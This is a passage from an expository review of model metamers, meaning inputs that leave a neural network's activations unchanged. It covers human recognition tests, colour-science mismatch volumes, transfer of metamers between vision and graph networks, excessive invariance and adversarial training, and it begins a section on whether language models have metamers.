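Later studies have not repeated the human test on newer networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) added vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them with attention. Late-stage metamers of single networks were still unrecognisable, but the study assessed this with classifiers and automatic measures of image quality, not with people. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) did use human judges, but its scenes were metamers for people, not for a network. Neither study shows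 how well people would recognise metamers of the multimodal models of 2025 and 2026, which handle both images and text.

Newer models learn from far more data and for a wider range of tasks, so they might have more recognisable metamers, but the 2023 results give some reason to doubt that data alone would be enough. The five networks trained on larger datasets also had unrecognisable late-stage metamers. Training on more data tends to help networks cope with unusual images such as line drawings and silhouettes, but across 26 networks, those that coped better did not tend to have more recognisable metamers (correlations of −0.16 and −0.17 on two benchmarks). Whether the same holds for models trained on several tasks at once is an open question, which researchers could test with the existing method on any model whose weights are available.

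### Might people have private metamers too?

Feather and colleagues raise an objection to their own conclusion. Each person's visual system may also ignore some differences that everyone else's detects. If an experimenter could make metamers of one person's visual system, other people might see only noise in them. Unrecognisable metamers would then be normal for any system that recognises things, rather than a fault specific to networks. Nobody can test this directly, because the search for metamers requires access to the system's internal responses and connection strengths, which no one has for a brain.

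The two classifiers of Nanda and colleagues support the objection. They differed only in their random starting weights but often did not share each other's metamers, so by this standard one network can fail as a model of the other.

Feather and colleagues reply that several changes to a network's training or design substantially reduced its private invariances. These invariances are therefore not inevitable in recognition. This is a good answer to the claim that every recognition system must have them to the same degree, but it is not direct evidence about people. Evolution and experience might have removed such invariances from human vision or left many in place.

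The main finding also holds despite the objection. If twenty people see no cat in a metamer of a cat, the network is insensitive to something that matters to all of them, so it is a poor model of how any of them recognises cats. But it is still uncertain whether the network differs more from people than people differ from each other.

### Letting people's answers steer the search

To learn more about human metamers, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026; preprint 2025) changed photographs step by step in *MAME*, using each participant's answers to decide how large the next change should be. A network supplied only the directions of change.

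The researchers chose a ResNet50 with adversarial training because its metamers had been relatively recognisable in the 2023 study. At an early, a middle and a late stage of the network, they measured how strongly each pair of filters responded together across the whole image, which gives a summary of texture that ignores position. They then used independent component analysis to find features of this summary that varied independently across 1,000 photographs. They kept three features per stage and could increase or decrease each one, which gave 18 directions of change.

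Eight participants looked at a fixed point while images appeared 4, 8 or 12 degrees to the side. They saw a photograph and its altered version, then one of the two again, and said which it was. The alteration became smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after one mistake. Its size therefore settles at the level where a person answers correctly about 71 per cent of the time. Each participant completed 25 trials for each of 54 combinations of direction and position.

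People needed much larger changes at the early stage than at the later ones. At 4 degrees, the average threshold was 50.7 for the early stage, 0.51 for the middle one and 0.17 for the late one, in units of how much each feature varies across photographs. These numbers are hard to compare, because the features account for different shares of the variation at each stage. Kamao and colleagues therefore also measured how much the images themselves had changed at the threshold. Four measures, including simple contrast, gave the same overall pattern. People also needed larger changes at 8 and 12 degrees than at 4 for the early and middle stages, but position had little effect for the late stage.

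Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network's early processing is less like human vision than its later processing. This is compatible with the finding that early-stage metamers are the easiest to recognise, because the two experiments measure different things. Feather's team made changes that did not affect the network's response and tested whether people noticed them. In MAME, every change affects the network's activations, and the experiment measures when people begin to notice. An early stage that preserves almost everything can do well on the first test and badly on the second, because it responds to details that people miss.

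The thresholds only approximate the boundary of a set of metamers, because someone who is right 71 per cent of the time can still see a difference on many trials. They also depend on the 18 directions taken from the network. Participants were fairly similar within those directions. At 4 degrees, the standard deviation between people was about a fifth of the average threshold for the early and middle stages and about an eighth for the late one. This is some evidence against large private differences, but only for small changes to a photograph along a few chosen directions. A private human metamer that looked nothing like the original to anyone else would probably lie much further from the original than the images tested here.

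## Do different networks share their metamers?

To test whether two networks share a metamer, an experimenter makes the metamer using one network, feeds it to the other, and checks whether the second network also responds to it as it does to the reference. This is easy with networks, but nobody can make metamers of one person's visual system and show them to someone else. Colour scientists have studied the same problem for eyes and cameras, and their theory describes what such a test measures.

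### Metamer mismatch volumes

Take all the surfaces that match a surface x for one set of sensors, and view them through a different set. Because of observer metamerism, they will usually no longer match, and the single response spreads out into a range of responses. Logvinenko, Funt and Godau, in *Metamer Mismatching*, write Φ for the responses of the first set of sensors and Ψ for those of the second. The *metamer mismatch volume* of x is then

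Ψ(Φ⁻¹(Φ(x)))

Φ(x) is the first observer's response to x, and the preimage Φ⁻¹(Φ(x)) is the set of all surfaces that produce this response. Applying Ψ to this set gives the second observer's responses to those surfaces. If the second observer accepts all of the first observer's matches to x, the result is a single point. Otherwise it is a region, and the larger the region, the more the second observer's responses can vary among surfaces that the first observer cannot tell apart.

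The same construction works for lights. For the four-band eye, the metamers of light x run in a straight line from (6, 0, 7⅓, 2⅓) to (½, 11, 0, 6). A second observer has the same first two cones, but its third cone has sensitivities (0, 0, 2, 2) instead of (0, 0, 1, 2). Across these metamers, its first two responses stay at 12 and 17, while its third falls from 19⅓ to 12. The mismatch volume is therefore a line 7⅓ units long. For human eyes, it is usually a solid region in the three-dimensional space of cone responses.

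Changing the lamp has the same mathematical effect as changing the sensors. Logvinenko, Godau and Funt (2012) illustrate this in *Metamer Mismatch Volumes* with one sensor under two lamps. Surfaces that produce a response of 35 under standard daylight can produce anything from 20.5 to 58 under a standard incandescent lamp. Logvinenko and colleagues suggest measuring a camera's colour error by the size of the mismatch volume between human cones and the camera's sensors, and say that the sensors with the smallest volumes will be the most accurate.

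The size of the mismatch volume also depends on x. The light (1, 0, 0, 0) has no metamers but itself for the four-band eye, so the volume is a single point whoever the second observer is. A fair comparison of two observers therefore needs many reference lights or surfaces.

### One metamer is one point

For two networks, Φ stands for the activations at a chosen stage of the first, and Ψ for those at a chosen stage of the second. Feeding the second network the reference gives one point in the mismatch volume, and feeding it one of the first network's metamers gives another. The volume is at least as wide as the distance between these points, but it could be much wider.

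In the four-band example, (4.7, 2.6, 5.6, 3.2) is a metamer of x. The second observer's third response is 17.6 for this light and 18 for x, so someone who tested only this metamer would conclude that the two observers nearly agree. Other metamers of x lower that response to 12. A large difference in such a test shows that two networks disagree, but a small one may only reflect the choice of metamer.

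Colour scientists used to have a similar problem, because earlier methods sampled matching surfaces and plotted the second observer's responses to them. This gave points inside the volume but did not show where its edge was. Logvinenko and his co-authors can calculate the edge because the sensors are linear, which makes the volume convex. The surfaces that reach the edge reflect either all or none of the light at each wavelength. No such calculation is available for deep networks, and a gradient search favours some metamers over others, so the points it finds may not be typical.

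### Other networks as judges

Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers from their human experiments to all the other networks trained for the same sense, and recorded how often those networks chose the right category. The 28 other networks tested on a standard ResNet50's late-stage metamers mostly failed to recognise them, and networks did little better with metamers from the self-supervised networks. Other hearing networks recognised the standard speech network's metamers more often, perhaps because all the hearing networks begin with the same fixed model of the inner ear.

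At late stages, the networks rarely recognised one another's metamers, so Feather and colleagues infer that many of a network's invariances are peculiar to it. If all the networks ignored the same differences that people notice, for example because they had learned from the same photographs, each would recognise the others' metamers, however strange these looked to people. Feather and colleagues also raise the possibility that people have such private invariances.

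The more often people recognised the metamers generated from a stage of a network, the more often other networks tended to recognise them too. Across 219 stages of vision networks and 144 stages of hearing networks, the correlation between the two recognition rates was 0.86 for one sense and 0.94 for the other. Other networks could therefore serve as a quick screen for metamers that people will not recognise.

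Depth alone could account for much of these correlations, because almost any observer recognises early-stage metamers, while late-stage ones are hard for both people and other networks. The correlations show that people and other networks tend to fail at the same stages, but not that they fail on the same images. The main evidence for private invariances is that the networks fail to recognise each other's late-stage metamers.

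### Measuring shared invariance

Category labels are a coarse way to compare networks, since a network can give two images the same label even if its activations for them are very different. Nanda and colleagues compare the activations instead, with a measure called STIR (similarity through inverted representations):

STIR(m₂ | m₁) = (1/k) Σ S(m₂(X), m₂(X′))

Here m₁ is the network used to make the metamers and m₂ is the network being tested. X is a batch of images, and X′ contains a metamer of each image. S measures the similarity between m₂'s activations for X and X′, and the formula averages this over k batches.

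For S, Nanda and colleagues used linear *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). It measures how similar the activations are for every pair of images in one batch, does the same for the other batch, and compares the two patterns of similarity. Researchers normally use CKA to compare two networks' activations for the same natural images. Nanda and colleagues instead compared one network's activations for two sets of images, the originals and another network's metamers.

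The two uses can produce very different scores. Nanda and colleagues' two classifiers were ResNet18 networks trained from different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their similarity was 0.967 by the usual comparison, but their STIR, based on 1,000 images, was 0.605 in one direction and 0.562 in the other. The networks responded similarly to photographs, but comparing those responses doesn't show which changes each network ignores. That requires changing the input in a way that keeps the first network's activations the same, then checking whether the second network's activations change.

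In the networks that Nanda and colleagues compared, STIR was typically lower in later layers than in earlier ones. Pairs of networks with residual connections tended to have relatively high scores.

A low STIR score is more informative than a high one, because the score can be high even when the activations don't match. CKA ignores rotation and overall scale, so if every metamer produced exactly twice the activations of its original, STIR would be 1, although none of the pairs would match within a reasonable tolerance.

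The ordinary STIR search also uses only one metamer for each image in a batch, starting from random pixels. For a stricter test, Nanda and colleagues searched for metamers that the second network would treat as differently as possible, by minimising

‖m₁(x′) − m₁(x)‖ − ‖m₂(x′) − m₂(x)‖

In colour terms, this is a search for the far edge of the mismatch volume instead of any point inside it. The scores for the two ResNet18 networks dropped to 0.085 and 0.064. Another pair, both with adversarial training, had scores of about 0.94 in the ordinary search, but these too fell below 0.1. Two networks can therefore share nearly all the metamers that an ordinary search finds and still respond very differently to others. A large difference in the second network can make up for a poor match in the first, so anyone using this objective has to check the first network's match separately.

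### Why transfer can work in only one direction

Suppose that inputs consist of three numbers. Network A outputs only x₁, and network B outputs both x₁ and x₂. For the reference (1, 2, 3), the metamers are:

| Network | Output | Inputs that match (1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ | (1, anything, anything) |
| B | x₁ and x₂ | (1, 2, anything) |

Every metamer of B is also a metamer of A, so an experimenter who tested only B's metamers on A would find perfect agreement. The two networks still differ, because (1, 5, 3) matches the reference for A but not for B.

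In the same way, dichromats accept the colour matches of people with three classes of cone, but those people don't accept all of the dichromats' matches. Two people with three classes of cone each can't differ in this one-sided way, because their null spaces have the same number of dimensions. If one null space lies inside the other, the two are identical.

Nanda and colleagues give the extreme case of a network whose output never changes. Any other network's metamers are also metamers for this one, but its own can be any input. At the other extreme, a network that copies its input has no metamers except the reference, so whatever it generates will transfer perfectly. Neither network has learned anything useful. Good transfer can mean that the generating network discards little of its input, or that the network being tested discards a lot.

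Usually, metamers transfer better between two networks in one direction than in the other, but neither network's set of metamers contains the other's. Nanda and colleagues compared a standard ResNet18 with an adversarially trained one. For metamers made on the adversarially trained network and tested on the standard one, STIR was 0.509 and the two networks agreed on the label for 56 per cent of them. In the opposite direction, the figures were 0.405 and 14 per cent.

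### Matching several networks at once

If private invariances make metamers unrecognisable, matching several networks at once should help, because a change that only one network ignores will alter the responses of the others. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* tests this idea with groups of three or four networks. The search ran for 40,000 steps, switching networks every 10 steps, and used stages at about 20, 50 and 80 per cent of each network's depth. About 25 networks not used to make the metamers then classified them.

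The other networks recognised late-stage metamers well when these came from groups of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, but not when they came from groups of standard transformers. Other networks also often misclassified the images produced by groups of adversarially trained transformers, even though they looked natural.

The study attributes the difference to the networks' designs and suggests that convolutional networks process images more as people do. But the mix of networks used to judge the metamers may also have contributed. More than two-thirds of the 31 networks in the study's pool were convolutional, and convolutional networks may share more invariances with each other than with other kinds of network. Testing each group's metamers separately on convolutional networks and on transformers would help distinguish these explanations.

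The researchers also drew 100 random groups of two to ten networks and matched them at the middle stage, using 80 images. Other networks recognised 75 per cent of the resulting metamers on average. Many groups included adversarially trained networks, so this figure does not isolate the effect of matching several networks.

Adding networks to a group should eventually make its metamers easier for people to recognise, even if none of the networks resembles human vision. An exact group metamer must match the reference for every network, so adding a network can shrink the set of metamers but never enlarge it, and the reference always stays in the set. In the three-number example, adding a third network, with output x₃, to A and B leaves only the reference. Recognisable group metamers are therefore weak evidence that the individual networks ignore the right things. But if every network in the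 group ignores something that people notice, the group's metamers can still differ from the reference in that respect.

### Families of networks

Ono and colleagues measured transfer on a much larger scale, using 80 image classifiers from 15 families, such as VGG, ResNet and ViT. They used each classifier to build *encoding models*, which predict a person's brain activity from an image. An encoding model reduces the activations at one layer of the classifier to 256 numbers, then uses weighted sums of these to predict the response of each small block of tissue in a brain scan. They built one model per classifier for each of eight people and two visual areas, V1 and hV4 (the human counterpart of V4), for a total of 1,280 models.

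The metamers in this study match predicted brain responses, not the classifiers' raw activations. Very different activations can lead to the same prediction, so the results apply to the classifier combined with the fitted prediction and could differ for the classifier alone.

Ono and colleagues made one metamer per model family for each of 600 combinations of person, visual area and target image, which gave 9,000 metamers. Each metamer was made to match the target on all the family's models for that person and area at once. They tested each metamer on the models of every family, including those fitted to the other people.

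The transfer score is the negative of the squared error, divided by the typical squared distance between responses to unrelated images. It averaged −0.087 when metamers were tested on the same family they were generated from, and −0.413 when they were tested on a different family. In terms of distance rather than squared distance, these errors are about 29 and 64 per cent of what is typical between responses to unrelated images. Transfer between families was far from perfect, but the metamers preserved some of what other families respond to. The scores within families had an advantage because the search had matched the metamers to models from the same family, often the same models used to test them.

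To find out why some pairs of families had better transfer than others, Ono and colleagues divided each score into four parts:

T(F, G) = μ + r(F) + c(G) + R(F, G)

T(F, G) is the score for metamers made with family F and tested on family G, and μ is the average score over all pairs of different families. r(F) measures how well F's metamers transfer in general, and c(G) measures how well G generally preserves its responses to other families' metamers. R(F, G) is the remainder, which is specific to the pair.

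When the models came from the same person as the metamers, the family-wide terms accounted for an average of 83 per cent of the variation in how well metamers transferred between pairs of models, with both directions combined. They also accounted for 91 per cent of the imbalance between directions, measured in squared differences. Pairs still had some consistent differences that these terms missed, as including R reduced the error in predicting scores for new target images by a further 6.4 per cent.

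VGG and MobileNet show the two roles most clearly. In one set of tests, their overall levels of transfer were almost the same, but VGG's metamers worked relatively well on other families, while other families' metamers changed VGG's responses more than average. MobileNet showed the opposite pattern. Based on the family-wide terms alone, metamers made with VGG and tested on MobileNet should score about 0.35 higher than those made with MobileNet and tested on VGG.

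One possible reason is that VGG ignores less than MobileNet, as network B ignores less than network A. But the VGG family had eight classifiers and the MobileNet family had three, so VGG's metamers had to work on more models at once. That alone could bring them closer to the target and help them transfer. Family sizes ranged from one to 15, and Ono and colleagues acknowledge that unequal constraints may explain part of the imbalance.

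Much of the pattern was already present in the classifiers, before the fit to brain data. Ono and colleagues repeated the evaluation on the 256 numbers alone, without the step that predicts brain responses. The pattern of scores between families then had an average correlation of 0.92 between different people's models, compared with 0.86 for the full models. The fitted predictions also contributed, because the part of the pattern that these simpler scores could not predict still correlated at 0.78 between people, and this correlation was close to zero when random weights replaced the fitted ones.

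A network's broad type was a poor predictor of its transfer pattern. In the condition that Ono and colleagues examined in detail, they grouped families with similar transfer patterns and compared these groups with the division into convolutional, attention-based and hybrid networks. The two groupings agreed little more than they would by chance. The 2025 ensemble study found a contrast between convolutional networks and transformers, but it judged metamers by category labels. Ono and colleagues' result suggests that this contrast may not hold when transfer is measured in other ways, though it does not refute it. To separate the effect of a network's design from that of family size, they propose repeating the experiment with groups of equal size.

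## Why do networks ignore differences that matter, and what reduces this?

Late-stage metamers are often unrecognisable because networks ignore differences that people need to name the object. Jacobsen and colleagues call this excessive invariance and trace much of it to the usual way of training classifiers. Later studies tried other training methods and network designs, some of which helped.

### Swapping the ignored part of an image

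Write zₛ for the numbers that the reversible classifier of Jacobsen and colleagues uses as class scores, and zₙ for the final numbers that it ignores. Anyone can take the scores from one image, attach the ignored numbers from another, and run the network F backwards:

x* = F⁻¹(zₛ from the first image, zₙ from the second)

The result has exactly the same scores as the first image. This method, *metameric sampling*, needs one backward pass through the network instead of a gradient search.

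Suppose a network takes an input (x₁, x₂) and computes x₁ + x₂ as its score and x₁ − x₂ as its ignored number. The input (3, 1) gives 4 and 2, and the input (1, 5) gives 6 and −4. Combining the score 4 with the ignored number −4 and solving for x₁ and x₂ gives (0, 4). This is a metamer of (3, 1), but it is much closer to (1, 5).

The same thing happened with handwritten digits and with ImageNet photographs. The metamers looked like the second image, apart from some coloured blemishes in the photographs, and the probabilities of all 1,000 ImageNet classes were exactly those of the first. Jacobsen and colleagues got similar results with an ordinary ResNet-152, which is not reversible, so reversibility is not the cause. They used 3,000 steps of gradient descent to match all 1,000 scores, with no limit on how far the image could change.

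A shortage of training data is not always the cause either. In another test, a network classified points in 100 dimensions by which of two spheres they lay on. The spheres shared a centre and had radii of 1 and 10. After training on 500,000 points, the network made no mistakes on 100,000 new ones. Metameric sampling could still move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's classification.

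A simple rule can have such a fault and still get perfect test results. The rule calculates a point's distance from the centre using only the first 99 coordinates. If a point on the inner sphere has a last coordinate of 0, changing that coordinate to √99 (about 9.95) moves the point to a distance of √(1 + 99) = 10, which is on the outer sphere. The rule still places it on the inner one. An ordinary test would not reveal this, because random points on the outer sphere almost never have nearly all their length in one coordinate.

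### What cross-entropy rewards

Classifiers usually learn by minimising *cross-entropy*, which is −log p for each training example, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Suppose that all the cats in a training set have pointed ears and striped fur, and none of the dogs have either. A network that uses only the ears can reach as low a cross-entropy as one that uses both, so training does not require the network to use the fur.

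Jacobsen and colleagues put this in terms of *mutual information*. I(y; z) measures how much knowing z reduces uncertainty about the label y. A reversible network loses nothing, so the information that an image x carries about its label divides into two parts:

I(y; x) = I(y; zₛ) + I(y; zₙ | zₛ)

The second term is the information about the label that the ignored numbers add once the scores are known. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the label is worth one bit. If the scores reflect the ears, the first term is one bit and the second is zero, even though the fur alone would also identify the animal. Minimising cross-entropy increases the first term but does not stop zₙ from containing a second, unused description of the class.

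The digit network ignored numbers that could also be used to identify the digit. When Jacobsen and colleagues trained a separate classifier on those numbers alone, it misclassified 0.34 per cent of test digits, compared with 0.39 per cent for the network's own scores.

Self-supervised networks, whose late-stage metamers are also unrecognisable, may have a similar weakness. A network trained to match two crops of the same photograph can also learn only the cues it needs to do so.

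### Training the leftover numbers to be uninformative

As a remedy, Jacobsen and colleagues proposed the *independence cross-entropy loss*. A second network tries to predict the label from zₙ, while the main network learns both to classify correctly and to make the second network fail. For an example with label y, the main network minimises and the second network maximises

−log p(y | zₛ) + log q(y | zₙ)

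where p and q are the probabilities that the two networks give to the correct label. The full method has a further term that encourages zₛ and zₙ to be independent of each other.

A theorem describes what this should achieve when someone alters the images, under three assumptions:

- After training, zₙ contains no information about the label.
- The alteration does not add any.
- Knowing zₙ does not make zₛ more informative about the label.

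The third assumption rules out, for example, a label that depends only on whether two features agree, when neither feature is informative alone. Given these assumptions, the proof shows that the scores contain all the information about the label left in the altered images. The printed theorem is the stronger statement that the scores contain as much of this information as the original images did. That can't be right in general, because making every image blank satisfies the assumptions but destroys all the information.

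Even the first assumption did not hold. After the new training, a classifier trained on zₙ still identified 72 per cent of test digits correctly, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. But the metamers improved greatly. Swapping zₙ now changed a digit's style without changing which digit it was, and the error on ordinary test digits was no higher than before.

Jacobsen and colleagues also tested whether networks would learn a digit's shape when an easier cue was available. They gave every training digit either an extra pixel whose position revealed the digit's class or a background texture specific to that class. For the test, they removed the pixel or shuffled the textures. The table gives the percentage of errors.

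| Network and training | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8 | 87.8 |
| Reversible network, cross-entropy | 57.1 | 73.7 |
| Reversible network, independence loss | 34.7 | 60.0 |

The paper's headline improvements come from comparing the last row with the first, so they combine the effects of the loss and the design. For the same reversible design, the new loss reduced the error by about 22 and 14 percentage points, but the network still misread most of the digits with shuffled textures. The method also needs a reversible network, and the published tests of the new loss used only digits.

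### Adversarial examples are the mirror image

An *adversarial example* usually means an input altered so that a network changes its label although people see no relevant difference. Excessive invariance causes the opposite mistake, in which the network keeps its label despite a change that people consider relevant.

| | People's label | Network's label |
|---|---|---|
| Usual adversarial example | Stays the same | Changes |
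| Invariance-based adversarial example | Changes | Stays the same |

The same image can show that a network is too sensitive to changes and that it is not sensitive enough. Suppose that people see a dog in an image and the network labels it "goose". If the image began as a photograph of a dog, the network was too sensitive to the alteration, and if it began as a photograph of a goose, the network was not sensitive enough. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the two cases differ only in the reference image. When the size of the alteration is limited, the image may count as only one kind of mistake, because it may be close to the original dog but far from any goose.

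The usual defence against adversarial examples is to train a network to keep its label whenever an image changes by less than some distance. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show that this can make networks more likely to ignore changes that matter. They replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with a Euclidean length of 19. Random noise of the same length is barely visible. A network that keeps its label under every change of that length must label the pineapple a goldfinch. With a smaller limit, the noise may still change the label.

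To avoid the conflict, a distance measure would have to place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Anyone who had such a measure could label a new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled one, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing the measure is as hard as solving the classification task.

They tested the trade-off on handwritten digits. For each digit, a program found the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to look more like it. No pixel could change by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. An alteration succeeded if at least 70 per cent of the people who judged it agreed on a new label. Of the program's 100 images, 37 succeeded, as did 88 per cent of those that one of the researchers drew by hand.

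When images of digits were altered so that people read them as a different digit, an ordinary network agreed with people 51 per cent of the time. Five networks built to resist adversarial examples agreed between 8 and 27 per cent of the time. These five had different designs and defences, but Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks that differed only in the size of change they had to tolerate. The larger that change, the less often the network agreed with people, and even networks trained to tolerate changes of less than 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

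One of the tested networks was mathematically proven to keep the correct label for at least 87 per cent of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's 100 images, it kept the original label 96 times, but its label matched people's 63 times. On the hand-drawn images, its label matched people's 12 per cent of the time. The proof is valid, but it defines the original label as correct even when people see a different digit.

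Such a network can still do well on ordinary digits because the digits in this collection are centred, upright and almost purely black and white. For example, counting the pixels brighter than one half helps to identify an 8. If all pixels are 0 or 1, changing them by up to 0.4 does not affect this count. Rotating and shifting the digits during training made networks agree with people more often, but those trained to tolerate large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

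Reducing a linear stage's excessive sensitivity to some changes can make it ignore others that matter. Suppose the stage magnifies changes in its most sensitive direction 1,000 times as much as changes in its least sensitive direction. Scaling it down until the largest magnification is 1 reduces the smallest to 0.001, so the stage almost ignores changes in the least sensitive direction. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe this trade-off for linear maps. It is not inevitable, because training can also change the ratio between the two magnifications.

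Balasubramanian and colleagues found that adversarial training had mixed effects on photographs. In the triangles between a source photograph and two of the images made from it, the training raised a ResNet-50's average confidence in the source's class from 0.56 to 0.83. For DeiT-S, a vision transformer, it lowered the average from 0.68 to 0.59, and some of the final images showed visible traces of the source. They doubt that there is a simple cure. Teaching a network to separate two classes might help if it confused only those two, but these high-confidence images extend towards every other class.

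### Which changes make metamers more recognisable?

Feather and colleagues compared standard and adversarially trained versions of ResNet50 and AlexNet in vision experiments with 20 participants for each design. People recognised the metamers of every adversarially trained version significantly more often than those of the standard one, contrary to what the results above might suggest. Training on random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones did not have this benefit. Late-stage metamers were still harder to recognise than natural images, and the 16-way test may overstate how recognisable they are, since people can choose the right category even for a badly distorted image.

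The two findings are compatible because Tramèr and colleagues studied images with the same label, which can still produce different activations, while metamers are matched on activations. Tramèr and colleagues also cite evidence that adversarial training makes it harder to find two images that look different to people but have nearly the same scores. A defence can therefore make a network's labels too stable and also make its late-stage metamers more recognisable.

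Feather and colleagues also tried adversarial training on speech networks. Adversarial changes to the sound wave made metamers significantly more recognisable for four of the five networks trained with them. Changes to the *cochleagram*, the output of the networks' fixed model of the inner ear, helped more, so adversarial training may sometimes work better when the changes are made at an intermediate stage than when they are made to the input.

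Another improvement came from reducing *aliasing*, which occurs when a network shrinks an image by keeping only some of its values. Suppose a row of pixels is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and the network keeps every second value. It gets 0, 0, 0, but if the pattern moves by one pixel, it gets 1, 1, 1. Averaging neighbouring pixels first gives ½ in both cases. LowpassAlexNet is a version of AlexNet that filters out fine detail before shrinking. Its metamers were much more recognisable than AlexNet's at intermediate stages, but showed little improvement at the final ones.

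Both remedies also made metamers easier for other networks to recognise, though for LowpassAlexNet this applied only to the intermediate stages. Feather and colleagues conclude that the changes removed some of each network's private invariances. If adversarial training had only replaced them with new private ones, other networks would not have recognised the metamers more easily.

### Why robustness does not explain the improvement

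Across 26 vision networks, robustness (how well a network keeps its accuracy on adversarial examples) had a correlation of 0.73 with how often people recognised final-stage metamers. Most of that correlation came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the others, because the adversarially trained networks did better on both measures. Among 25 adversarially trained networks from a public benchmark, the correlation was only 0.31 and not significant (P = 0.099), though a sample this small does not rule out a moderate relation.

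VOneAlexNet is a version of AlexNet that begins with fixed filters modelled on V1, with noise added to the filters' responses during training. It was about as robust as another version, LowpassAlexNet, and both were more robust than standard AlexNet. But people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers much more often than VOneAlexNet's, so equal robustness does not guarantee equally recognisable metamers.

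A robustness test takes images that look the same to people and checks whether the network gives them the same label. A metamer test starts from images that the network treats as the same. A network could therefore pass the robustness test for every photograph and still treat each one as the same as patterns that look like noise.

Feather and colleagues suggest that the brain may recognise things without discarding much. It could, for example, represent an object's identity and pose in separate directions and use only the identity to name the object. Training networks on several tasks might encourage this, since a detail useless for one task may be needed for another. The researchers also expected generative models, which learn how likely an image is given its category, to have more recognisable metamers, but in 2023 they knew of no way to build such models for human-level recognition at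 scale.

### A test further from the reference

A later method looks for images as far as possible from the reference, instead of accepting whatever a metamer search finds. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for images that kept the activation of a category's output unit, such as the one for "cup", as steady as possible while changing the pixels, or the activations at an earlier stage, as much as possible. The search repeatedly varies the input to an image generator and keeps the best results, without using gradients.

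Twenty-five people sorted the images into 12 categories. They recognised images from an adversarially trained ResNet50 more often than images from a standard one, in line with the metamer results. But this advantage shrank when the search changed deeper stages, because the adversarially trained network's images became harder to recognise and the standard network's became easier.

These images are not metamers by the standard of Feather and colleagues, because the search is designed to preserve only one unit's activation, and only loosely. In one set of tests, that activation fell by 34 per cent on average. The generator is also biased towards natural-looking images. Even so, the result suggests that adversarial training does less to stop a network from ignoring differences in complex features than differences in pixels.

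The kind of adversarial training may also matter. The networks in the human test were trained to tolerate changes of limited Euclidean length. Tausani and colleagues instead used a network trained with a limit on the change to each pixel, and images generated from its deeper stages were no harder to recognise than those from earlier stages. However, they measured recognition using other networks with the same type of training, so the result may not apply to people.

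### Metamers of graph networks

A graph neural network processes a graph, in which the nodes might be research papers and the links citations. Each node has a list of features, such as the words a paper contains, and each layer combines a node's features with those of its neighbours. Xu and colleagues made metamers for six such networks on five graphs by matching activations at the first layer.

They kept the links fixed and started from random features with the same mean and spread as the originals. They then used gradient descent to adjust the features to match the activations, as in the searches for images. Most of the graphs have features that can only be 0 or 1, which can't change in small steps. For these graphs, they kept a continuous value for each feature and used those values to calculate the gradient, but set the highest values to 1 and the rest to 0 when running the network.

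The cosine similarity between the metamers' features and the original features was only 2 to 46 per cent, but the networks gave 82 to 99.9 per cent of the nodes the same label as before. Xu and colleagues combined the similarity s and the share of unchanged labels m into a *consistency score*, sm + (1 − s)(1 − m). A low score is supposed to indicate excessive invariance. The table gives examples for two networks, in per cent.

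| Network and graph | Feature similarity | Unchanged labels | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 11 | 96 | 14 |
| GCN, Squirrel | 5 | 84 | 19 |
| Graphormer, Cora | 15 | 95 | 19 |
| Graphormer, Squirrel | 46 | 83 | 48 |

The score can be misleading. GCN scores higher on Squirrel than on Cora because more labels changed, even though its Squirrel metamers are less like the original. If the activations matched exactly, no labels would change, so a poor match can raise the score. There was also no test with people, who could not easily interpret these features anyway. A low cosine similarity shows that the features changed a lot, but not that the changes matter for the task.

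Networks that learn how much weight to give each neighbour, such as Graphormer, generally scored highest. Xu and colleagues also tried adversarial training, residual connections, and replacing ReLU with ELU, which, unlike ReLU, does not turn all negative sums into zero. All three raised the score, adversarial training most consistently. Widening the hidden layers from 16 to 32 and then 64 units also raised it. In four-layer networks, the score fell when the metamers matched a deeper layer.

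None of these changes removed the problem, and the small size of the first layer helps explain why. If each node has 500 features, a first layer with 16 units per node leaves a null space of at least 484 dimensions per node before any nonlinear function is applied. With 64 units, the null space still has at least 436 dimensions per node, and replacing ReLU can't make it smaller.

Metamers with different links were harder to make. For two of the networks, Xu and colleagues kept the features fixed and searched for new links. The resulting graphs were almost identical in structure to the originals, yet only about 80 per cent of the labels stayed the same. They concluded that such metamers do not exist for these networks. But their search missed the original links, which would have matched perfectly, so it may have missed other matches too.

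## Does a language model have metamers?

If a match means exactly equal activations, a language model almost certainly has no metamers. Pictures and sounds can vary continuously, but text consists of separate units, so there are only finitely many texts up to a given length, and a typical language model gives each of them a different internal state. However, rounding in the computer could make two of these states equal, and even a remaining difference may have almost no effect on what the model writes.

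A language model splits its input, the *prompt*, into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most language models are *decoder-only* transformers, in which the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The model predicts the next token from the *last-token state*, which is the final layer's activations at the last token, usually a few thousand numbers. The prompt affects this prediction only through the last-token state, so this is a natural stage at which to look for metamers.

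### The injectivity theorem

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that for almost all parameters (weights and biases), no two prompts have the same last-token state. They make four main assumptions:

- The vocabulary is finite and prompts have a maximum length.
- Every component of the network is *real-analytic*, which means that near any point it equals a convergent power series.
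- The parameters start as random draws from a distribution with a density, such as a normal distribution, so no particular value has a positive probability.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

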